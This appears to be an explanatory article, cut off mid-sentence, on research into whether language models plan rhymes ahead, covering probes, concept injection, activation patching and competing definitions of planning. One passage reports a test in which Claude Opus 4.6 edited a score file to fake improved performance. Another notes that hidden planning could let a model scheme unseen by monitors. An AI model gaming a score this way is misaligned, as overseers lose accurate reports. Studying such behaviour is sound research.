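# Can Removing and Inserting Concepts Show That Language Models Plan Ahead?

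## How can researchers look for a plan inside a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word is given the text so far, adds one word, and repeats the process with the longer text. This procedure doesn't require the program to look beyond the next word, yet its stories often arrive at an ending and its verse often rhymes. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picks a rhyme word before it writes the line that ends in it. Other researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download, with results that partly agree and partly conflict. Much of the disagreement is about how to recognise a plan among the numbers inside a model and what follows when an experimenter changes those numbers.

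### What happens between one word and the next

A language model reads and writes tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one may be several. The open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). A model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each adjust it.

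A language model's internal state consists of a vector, called an activation, for each token at each layer. These activations form a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. An experiment "at the line break, in layer 20" concerns one cell of this grid. The activations at a single position across layers make up the residual stream, the model's running state for that token.

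Each layer has two parts. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately, while attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the end of the text into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

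A language model could carry a choice it hasn't yet written down from one token to the next, even though each run produces only one token and the next run starts with only the fixed weights and the text so far. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so adding a token at the end doesn't change the activations before it. The activations at a line break are therefore the same on every later run, and each later position can use them. A word selected at the line break could thus influence the whole next line before it appears in the text.

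### Improvising a rhyme or planning it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line must both rhyme with the first and make sense after it.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) distinguishes two ways a language model could produce a rhyme. It could improvise, choosing the rhyme word only when it has to write it, or it could plan, committing to a candidate ending before the line begins and writing the line to lead to it.

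The finished line doesn't show whether the model planned it. A model planning to end on "rabbit" would have written "like a starving" to lead up to that word, but a model that was improvising might have written the same phrase just to compare the hunger to something, then chosen "rabbit" because the line had to end with a rhyme for "grab it" and a rabbit fit with the carrot. In a review of this line of research, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath include whether models truly plan, or only convincingly fake it, among the questions that are hard to resolve from behaviour alone.

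Improvisation was also the more natural guess. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected to find one pathway for the meaning and another for the rhyme, with the two meeting at the last word.

Researchers are looking for a plan that the model never writes down, unlike the long reasoning that many current models produce as readable text before they answer. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call planning explicit when the plan is part of the model's output and implicit when it exists only in the activations. They study rhyme because the rhyming word comes at the end of the line and must match a known sound, but the words immediately before it do not determine it. An experimenter therefore knows where to look for the outcome and can intervene several words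 earlier.

People supervise AI systems largely by reading what they write. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that unspoken planning could let a model scheme without alerting whoever monitors its text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes unspoken processing in a test where Claude Opus 4.6, asked to improve a system's performance score, edited the score file instead. A pattern linked to the word "manipulation" was active inside the model as it typed the false values. This is evidence of a hidden assessment, but it doesn't show how far ahead a model can silently arrange its own output. Rhyming couplets give researchers a small, harmless setting in which to study that question.

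### Features and the networks that find them

An activation may contain thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom has a meaning that a person could name. Neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, are often hard to interpret too. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes them as frequently "polysemantic", meaning that one neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

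Researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in the space of activations that each tend to stand for one concept, such as the word "rabbit" or the state of Texas. They find features by training a separate network on the model's activations. The oldest common design, the sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Training penalises it for using many features at once, so each feature tends to specialise.

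A transcoder has a slightly different job. It receives what goes into an MLP and learns to predict what comes out. In Hanna and Ameisen's notation, it first computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

from the MLP's input h, where f is a simple nonlinear function and z records how active each feature is, with nearly all entries at zero. It then predicts the MLP's output as W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the vector that one feature contributes when it is active, so to turn a feature up or down is to add more or less of that column. A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea: a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of every MLP from that layer onward. The one that Lindsey and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

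Researchers label the features of these networks themselves. They look at the passages in which a feature is most active and at the tokens it makes more likely, then write a label, so "the rabbit feature" is a person's summary and could be wrong. The networks are also approximations. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with their best cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of a varied set of test prompts. If a model keeps a plan in a form the transcoder did not learn, a search through the transcoder's features will not find it.

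Researchers may not always need the auxiliary network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do, and they traced the computation directly through the neurons.

An attribution graph shows how features combine on one prompt. Its nodes are input tokens, active features, possible outputs and approximation errors, and each arrow shows how much one node directly adds to another. The graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues use it to form hypotheses, which they then test on the model itself. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In May 2025, Anthropic announced public code for drawing these graphs on open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

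### Reading the state and changing it

Experiments on planning repeatedly use four tools. One only reads the model's internal state, and the other three change it. Lincroft and colleagues explain that this difference matters because reading a state shows what information it contains, while changing it shows whether the model uses that information.

**Probe.** A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses rhyming couplets, such as one whose lines end in "fright" and "night". An experimenter records the activations at the line break for many such couplets, trains a classifier to predict the sound that will end the second line, and tests it on couplets that were not in the training set. If the classifier does much better at the line break than at other positions, information about the rhyme is concentrated there.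 This doesn't show that the model uses that information. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its future tokens very well, even though the task requires no planning.

Some tools for reading activations don't need a separate classifier for each question. The logit lens applies the model's own final step directly to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between, and produces a ranked list of tokens. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, corrects for the way representations change from layer to layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, summarized in *A global workspace in language models*, introduced this method. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in an activation shifts the model's output at that position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The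 resulting list contains words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, not necessarily next. Anthropic reports that a planned rhyme word appears in this list at the start of the line.

**Ablating** a feature means removing its contribution to see what changes. Hanna and Ameisen gave models from the open Qwen-3 family the beginning "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the noun that follows. When they set the features for "accountant" to zero, and did the same with the corresponding features on similar prompts, the models became less likely to produce "an" where it was the correct article. A stronger version, usually called suppression, pushes a feature below zero. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, hold features at a negative multiple of their normal value. Ablation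 is imprecise because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, an activation carries many kinds of information at once, and removing it will disturb the output if the model needed any of them.

**Injection.** Here the experimenter adds a feature or direction that the model did not produce on this text. The direction can come from a transcoder, but it need not. Maar and colleagues collected first lines from ten rhyme families, used 85 lines from each to estimate directions, and averaged the activations at the end of the line within each family. The difference between two averages gives a direction that leads from one rhyme to the other:

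steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

The factor of 1.5 makes the effect more consistent. The researchers add this vector at only one token, then let the model write the next line without further intervention. Given a first line that ends in "a bird's wing", the open model Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector for "-ight" added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers added the vector before the line began, and the two versions differ from the third word on.

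*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 Anthropic study, also uses the phrase "concept injection" for much the same operation, but its subject is introspection. The researchers added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This measures whether a model can report on its own state, which is not evidence about planning, because a model could plan its rhymes without being able to make such reports and could name an injected concept without planning anything.

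**Activation patching** replaces an activation with the one that the same model computed at the corresponding place in a different prompt. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two landmarks. The model first processes a sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and the experimenter saves its activations. The model then processes a matching sentence about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum sentence again, this time overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer changes to "Paris", the saved activation carried enough information about the Eiffel Tower to change the answer.

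The choice of the other prompt determines what a patching experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a patch from "The Louvre is in", which locates the part of the model that handles the landmark, with a patch from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, which locates the part that handles the language. In injection, the experimenter chooses how strongly to add a vector, and adding too much may push the model into a state that ordinary text would never produce. Patching instead inserts an activation that the model produced on the other prompt, at the strength it had there, but that activation also carries everything else that distinguishes the two prompts.

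For this reason, it is best to copy activations between poems that are nearly identical. Jacopin took two poems that differed almost only in the rhyme at the end of their third lines, copied the activations at the line break from one into the other at every layer, and had the model write the fourth line. If those activations held a plan that determined the rhyme, the new line should have ended with the other poem's rhyme. It almost never did in the small open models Jacopin tested.

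## What did the rabbit and habit experiment do and find?

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line about the carrot. The model added its most likely token at each step, producing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers wanted to know what made "rabbit" the most likely word after "starving".

The attribution graph led back to the line break between the couplet's two lines. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, in which case most of the work of choosing the rhyme would have taken place at "starving", the last token before it.

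### From the sound of "it" to "rabbit"

The researchers computed the graph backwards from "rabbit", but this description follows the order in which the model works. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et". These activate features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline position. When the model reaches "starving", those word features strengthen another group of features that promotes "rabbit" as the next word. The full graph also contains features for words with an "ab" sound, which "rabbit" and "habit" share with "grab".

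The "rabbit" feature at the line break is a planned-word feature, which means it stands for a word and is active before the model begins the line that ends in that word. "Habit" was active alongside it. Lindsey and colleagues regard this as a sign of planning because the model seems to hold several alternatives rather than just predict its own output. But a prediction can also cover several possible words, so the graph alone doesn't show whether the model is planning or only predicting.

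The published diagram greatly simplifies the underlying graph, because the researchers grouped features with similar roles by hand and left many others out. One feature, active late in the network just before the rhyme, makes "rabbit" less likely and the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they couldn't change the groups to suit the results.

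The graph also takes the model's attention as given, so it shows that information from the newline position reached "starving", but not why the model attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues, who developed the method, list this as one of its main limitations.

### Suppressing "rabbit" and injecting "green"

The researchers then intervened on the model. To change a feature, they chose a range of layers and calculated what the MLPs in that range would output with the feature turned up or down. They fixed the outputs at those values and let the later layers respond. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this nearly guarantees some results. If the graph has an arrow from one feature directly to another, turning down the first will turn down the second, because the arrow already represents that direct effect. The informative effects are further downstream, and Lindsey and colleagues give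 most weight to changes in the words the model writes.

In the first round, they kept the second line fixed up to "starving" and measured the probability of each possible last word. At the newline position, they suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme sound and injected features for other words and sounds. These changes strongly affected the last word.

Next, they tested where the intervention had to be applied. They suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green", repeating this at one token after another. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. The "green" feature came from a different poem, where it played the same role as "rabbit" does here. It is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings.

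The injection is more informative than the removal in this test. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline position, so the researchers had little to remove anywhere else. But they could add "green" at any token, and adding it nearer the end of the line had no effect. If the feature made its word more likely wherever it was added, the later positions should have worked too.

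### Tracing the word "like"

A model could choose a rhyme early but not use that choice until it writes the rhyming word, so the researchers tested whether the candidate rhyme influenced the words in between. They computed a second graph for "like", which comes three words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features at the newline position appeared again, and in this graph they fed features that are active before comparison phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

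Lindsey and colleagues distinguish forward planning, in which the model considers well in advance what to write, from backward planning, in which it works back from that planned text to choose earlier words. The graph for "like" is their most direct evidence of backward planning in verse, and it covers only one word in one line.

Lindsey and colleagues also repeated the earlier interventions and had the model write the whole second line 500 times per experiment to estimate how often each final word occurred. Anthropic reports that when "rabbit" was suppressed, the model wrote a new line ending in "habit", which keeps the rhyme and still makes sense. When "green" was injected, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model changed the structure of its line to reach the new word. With 500 samples, each estimated frequency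 is accurate to within about four percentage points, but the estimates apply only to this couplet.

### Injecting the words into 25 other poems

To test more than the carrot example, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. That would be 35 of 50 lines if they generated one line for each word in each poem, but they don't report how many they generated.

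They published lines from four of the poems. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Another poem began "There once was a bot named Claude" and originally continued "Whose responses were never flawed". Injecting "green" changed the second line to "who tried to be helpful and green", and injecting "rabbit" changed it to "Who loved to chat like a rabbit".

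None of the eight published lines rhymes with the line before it. The injected word displaced the rhyme that the prompt called for, so these examples show the model ending a line with the experimenter's chosen word, but not completing the original rhyming task. Some lines also prepare for their endings better than others. A meadow leads naturally to "green", but a helpful chatbot does not. A few chosen examples are not enough to tell whether the model really adapts its lines to the injected word.

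One of the published successes doesn't contain the injected word. After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", the line listed for "rabbit" is "Soft and slow like a timid hare". Lindsey and colleagues don't say whether a line like this counts towards the 70%. The line suggests that the feature represents something broader than a single token, since the model ended on the closely related word "hare".

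### The authors' caveats

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or that the model may not always plan.

The first explanation is plausible. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for the largest transcoder they trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the features miss a good deal of what the MLPs do. A concept may also be split among several narrow features. They looked at twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The study doesn't show how much of the missing half such gaps account for, and the model may well have improvised some of those poems.

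The 70% figure doesn't fill this gap, because it measures how readily Claude 3.5 Haiku follows a word injected at the newline position. The model could end a line with an injected word even in a poem for which it had planned nothing itself. The search for planned-word features bears on how often the model places a word at that position on its own.

Lindsey and colleagues present all their case studies as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts. They call these a biased sample, because they kept the cases on which their tools worked. They tried to settle on each case before running the interventions to validate it, which limits the temptation to pick cases by how well the interventions turn out. The labour also helps to explain why there are few examples. According to Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens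 of words.

### Missing details and criticism

Lindsey and colleagues leave out several details needed to judge the 70%, including the injection strength they used on the 25 poems. Ameisen and colleagues describe the choice of strengths in this line of work as "somewhat ad-hoc". They often had to push a suppressed feature below zero before the output changed, and often injected a feature at well above its typical activation. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so interventions have to overcompensate. They also typically tried a range of layers and used the one with the largest effect. If Lindsey and colleagues tuned the strength or the layer for each poem, 70% is closer to the best result they could achieve than to a typical one.

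They also don't report how often the unmodified model ended these lines in "rabbit" or "green". It probably rarely did, since the four original lines they published end in "night", "all", "might" and "flawed", each chosen to rhyme.

The lack of a control with other features matters more. The researchers describe no test in which they injected random directions of the same size, or a feature that is active on the word "green" but had never served as a planned word. Ameisen and colleagues did add random directions to a model, but only to check how closely the transcoder's version of it behaves like the original. The researchers also don't report how they obtained the poems, what the model wrote in the other 30% of cases, or how many of the successful lines made sense.

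A project report for a later study of open models, posted on the funding site Manifund, criticized Anthropic for providing "a single piece of evidence" for a single prompt. This overlooks the 25 poems, but it is a fair description of most of the study, since both graphs, the test of each position and the runs of 500 samples all concern the carrot couplet.

Joshua Batson, the paper's corresponding author, still expected the finding to generalise, telling VentureBeat that this kind of planning is "probably happening all over the place". When a reader online was shocked that the team had ever doubted it, one of the researchers replied that they had considered several hypotheses, and that planning hadn't seemed the most obvious one for poetry. Emmanuel Ameisen, a co-author of *Biology*, later helped write a more restrained account, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, which concludes that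 models often identify a rhyme ahead of time, but that "even large models seldom plan far ahead".

### The same couplet on Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the carrot couplet with a newer model and a different tool, which they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two copies of a language model. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it in ordinary language. The second is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which encourages descriptions that capture as much of the activation as possible.

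The description for the newline position in Claude Opus 4.6 contained "rabbit" many times and also "habit", the same two candidates as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also contained made-up content, such as a sentence about wearing a white jacket that is not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that, because of such errors, the researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

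Their check was to edit the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then had the second copy turn both versions into activations. The difference between the two, Δ, is a direction that leads from the old ending to the new one. They added it at the newline position, in one layer:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here h is the original activation, ‖h‖ is its length, and α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

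At that strength and above, no line ended in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common final words, in roughly equal numbers, in lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, because some became partly incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50% and accept that the edit did not produce a fully coherent alternative plan.

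They also tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, it consistently produced "mouse" when applied at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The Haiku result supports the original study because it confirms the importance of the newline position without using transcoder features. The researchers suggest that the replacement may have failed in Claude Opus 4.6 because the plan matters most at another layer, is spread over several tokens, or was partly lost in the rebuilt activation.

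The prompt is a further weakness because the couplet had been public since March 2025 and may have been in Claude Opus 4.6's training data. If the model had memorized the couplet, it could represent "rabbit" at the line break because it was recalling the published line rather than composing a new one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their edit may simply have made "mouse" more likely in general, since the edited description contained that word. They avoided this problem in a separate experiment, in which a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt promised a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led the model to give more odd numbers, although the edit didn't name any number. The edit also worked better than adding a random vector. They don't describe a random-vector comparison for the couplet.

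## What must be true of a model before it counts as planning?

In the carrot couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, and that representation affected both the last word of the line and an earlier one. Researchers disagree about how much of this is required for planning. Some have accepted a readable representation of later text as sufficient, which makes planning common. Others also require that the representation shape the words leading up to that text, which far fewer experiments have shown.

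### Reading later words from a model's state

Researchers could predict a model's later words from its activations well before anyone traced how a model produces a rhyme. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether the activation for a single token contains enough information to predict the tokens after the next one. At some layers of the open model GPT-J-6B, they could predict its later output with more than 48% accuracy.

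Pal and colleagues didn't call this planning, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, but others have used that name for similar results. Pochinkov (2025) decoded the topic of a paragraph from models' activations just before they began writing it, and treated success as a sign of planning. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) formalized this standard in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They train a probe on a model's activations for a prompt, before the model has written anything, to predict some attribute of its response, such as length. If the probe does clearly better than chance, they conclude that the model has planned the response.

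The probes predicted six attributes: the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the model's answer to a multiple-choice question when it explains before answering, whether an answer will be correct, and whether the model will judge a factual statement correctly. They beat chance on all six and kept some of their accuracy on prompts from other datasets. They also predicted response length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it beforehand.

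A probe can succeed like this when the model has no plan. A story that opens beside a pond is more likely to feature a duck, so a probe that detects the pond can predict the duck, even if the model doesn't choose an animal until it has to name one. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether these representations influence what the model writes, and call showing this a primary challenge for later work.

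*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways an activation could come to contain useful information about later text. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and that information happens to be useful later too.

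To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. In ordinary training, an error at a late token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, which can teach the model to store information for later. They blocked these adjustments, so that each position learned only to improve its own prediction. If these "myopic" models perform much worse than ordinary ones, pre-caching must matter.

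They first used an artificial task in which pre-caching clearly pays. At each step n, the model receives a random number x and a switch z, which is 0 or 1, and must output

y_n = z_n × [sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n) × x_n

When the switch is off, the model only repeats the current number. When it is on, the model needs the sines of the previous ten numbers, which are hard to compute all at once. The ordinary models learned to compute each sine as its number arrived, even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the stored values were therefore never used. In that case, their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

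On ordinary text, small models such as GPT-2 did little pre-caching, but it mattered more in larger models, including Pythia 2.8B. Much of the information about later text that a probe can detect in a small model may therefore be breadcrumbs.

Pre-caching differs from planning, though. A model that stores a sine has computed a value it can use later, but it hasn't chosen anything it will later write. A planned word can also be useful immediately, as "accountant" is when a model has to choose between "a" and "an". So we can't tell whether a representation is a plan just from whether it helps with the next token.

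### Changing what the probe reads

Hanna and Ameisen used interventions to test the animal task from Dong and colleagues. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the prompts that led to the four most common animals, usually at least 600 prompts, and trained a probe on the activations at the last prompt token. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 at every layer but the first, close to the original result.

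They then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal, and copied the second prompt's last-token activations into the first at every layer. If the probe had been detecting a plan, the new sentence should have contained the second prompt's animal. It did in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested. In most cases, the animal didn't change.

This is good evidence against a plan stored at that token, but it doesn't show that the models chose their animals late. The models could still read the original story opening, and a plan spread over several tokens would have survived. Hanna and Ameisen also report that the intervention worked better on Llama-3-8B-Instruct than on the other models. They further object that the sentences weren't tailored to any particular animal. One story introduced "a small, curious fox", but the same description would have fitted a squirrel just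 as well.

### Controls for a probe

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as on their materials. To measure the skill, researchers train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, they might label every occurrence of "dog" a verb and every occurrence of "run" an adjective. The probe's selectivity is then

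selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe has found the property they were looking for.

Control tasks have their own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the paper, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that an activation contains no information about a random label. An activation usually identifies its word, and in this control task the word determines the label.

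A better control rules out the specific shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

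The same idea would work for couplets. If researchers shuffled the final words among couplets with the same rhyme sound, the control probe could learn the sound but not which word the model would choose. A probe that beat this control would be detecting information about the word itself, but its success still wouldn't show that the model used that information to write the line.

### Definitions that require an effect

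Hanna and Ameisen therefore make cause and effect part of their definition. A model that has read n tokens is planning if it has a representation of a later token or concept, t, that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- **Backward planning:** the representation causes the model to write a context that licenses t, meaning earlier words that make t fit.

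Requiring k to be greater than 1 excludes the next token, which every language model must represent in some form to write it.

Maar and colleagues use the same two terms more loosely. They define forward planning as creating representations that encode properties of a later "goal" token, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens in between. They use "successful planning" for cases that also meet the stricter requirements, which are that the representations help to cause the goal token and that the tokens in between make it more likely.

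Unlike Hanna and Ameisen's definition, Maar and colleagues' distinction between forward and backward planning allows for a plan that goes badly. They could describe Haiku's line about a chatbot that is "helpful and green" as successful forward planning with little or no successful backward planning. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, the line counts as planning only if the earlier words make "green" fit.

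Maar and colleagues' definition covers representations of a property, such as the sound "-ight", as well as of a specific word. A model that only retained the first line's rhyme sound could therefore meet the requirement for forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen's wording is narrower, but in their work on couplets they also treat features for rhyme sounds as the most likely planning features.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, define planning in a way that software can largely apply. Suppose the model is about to write the token y_n and will later write y_m. Let f be a feature in layer l at an earlier position t, and let W_l[f] be the direction that this feature adds to the activation. The feature must pass two tests.

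**Future-token encoding.** The model's unembedding matrix turns an activation into a score for every token. Feature f encodes y_m if y_m is among the K highest-scoring tokens when W_l[f] is multiplied by this matrix.

**Precursor influence.** Subtract α × W_l[f] from the residual stream at layer l and position t, for some α greater than 0, and let the model write again from position t + 1. The feature has precursor influence on y_m if all of the following happen:

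- y_n changes;
- at least one of the tokens y_{n+1}, …, y_{m−1} changes;
- y_m disappears from the output.

The model is planning for y_m if a single feature passes both tests. If a feature encodes y_m but affects the output only at the step just before y_m, Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation. They conclude that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, improvises when it completes the carrot couplet.

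The carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits the pattern of precursor influence. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the line to "His hunger was a powerful habit", which removed "rabbit" and changed the words leading up to it, starting with "like". But this doesn't show that the original words were preparing for "rabbit", because the test only requires them to change. A large enough α could also disrupt almost any sentence, so Nainani and colleagues have a "can't say" category for outputs that turn to nonsense. They also use it when y_m already appears in the prompt, since the model may only be attending to the earlier occurrence.

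In other ways, Nainani and colleagues' definition is very strict. In "an accountant", the planned word comes directly after "an", so no token in between could change. Read literally, the definition excludes the example on which Hanna and Ameisen base much of their case. It also misses features that represent a word without directly making it more likely. Hanna and Ameisen searched more widely, also accepting a feature if the planned word appeared in five of the ten passages that activated it most. Nainani and colleagues don't present their definition as complete, and they list the assumptions behind it.

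*Where's the Plan?* examines where in a model a plan is located. A position and layer contain a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe predicts the second rhyme word substantially better from there than from other positions. They form a "causally active planning site" if replacing the activation there with one from a poem with a different rhyme substantially redirects the new line towards that rhyme. Many of the models studied had the representation at the line break but no causally active site there, possibly because the line break attends to the first rhyme word and so picks up information about its sound, whether or not any later token uses it.

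Neither of these terms covers the words in between. A causally active site is therefore evidence of forward planning at most.

### Three difficult cases

A model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would wrongly count as planning by Dong and colleagues' standard. The definition of a planning-compatible representation avoids this mistake, since the later numbers are equally easy to predict from every position. Requiring the representation to affect what the model writes doesn't fully solve the problem. A feature for even numbers might have "2", "4" and "6" among its highest-scoring tokens. Subtracting it could make the model write odd numbers instead, and the feature would then pass both of Nainani and colleagues' tests. Hanna and Ameisen's phrase "token or concept" doesn't clearly exclude it either, because evenness is a concept. But the feature isn't a plan for a later number, because it favours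 every number in the sequence equally.

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, ran an experiment with a similar weakness. They had two open models write lists of 60 random guesses at people's heights, always choosing the most likely token. They then used regressions to predict each guess from the model's activation eight tokens earlier. Late in the lists, the regressions explained nearly 80% of the variation for one model and close to 100% for the other. Yan and colleagues interpret this as planning that grows stronger as the model reads more of its own output. But a list also becomes easier to predict when it settles into a repeating pattern, which doesn't require a plan.

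In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". If researchers remove that representation and the model no longer writes "Austin", the model has met the condition for forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen argue that it probably isn't planning backward, because predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital of Texas. Nainani and colleagues' definition also excludes this case, since "is" wouldn't change. But if copying in an activation from a sentence about France made the model write "Paris", the position of "Texas" would behave just like a causally active site. Copying activations can therefore detect ordinary recall as well as planning, and researchers can distinguish the two only by the effect on the words in between.

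A model might store a phrase such as "an accountant" as one unit, like a single long word. Choosing "an" would then be like writing the first of the four tokens in "Colosseum". The model must represent the whole name to begin it correctly, and that representation causes both the later tokens and the earlier ones that lead to them. Writing "Colosseum" therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, although few people would say that a model plans when it spells out a name.

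Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also choose the right verb in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", which are much less likely to be stored phrases. This is a reasonable answer, because the model must work out how many dogs remain before choosing the verb. Still, "is 1" could be a familiar pair of words even if the whole sentence is unfamiliar. The stored-phrase objection is weaker for the carrot couplet, because six words separate the line break from "rabbit" and "like a starving rabbit" isn't a stock phrase.

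### Does next-token training already teach a model to plan?

The definitions so far allow that a model may not plan, but there is also a mathematical argument that any sufficiently good next-token predictor must look ahead. Suppose a model has learned from four second lines, all equally common, and three of them begin with "His". To predict well, it must give "His" a probability of 75%, which is the sum of the probabilities of those three complete lines, including their endings. If poets avoid starting lines with "With" because such lines rarely reach a good rhyme, an accurate model will give "With" a low probability, even though the rhyme would come only at the end of the line.

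Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, state this in general form. An energy-based model gives a score to a whole sequence, so it naturally takes the ending into account. Blondel and colleagues prove that each such model corresponds to exactly one next-token model that gives the same probabilities. The next-token model's score for a token y after the text s is

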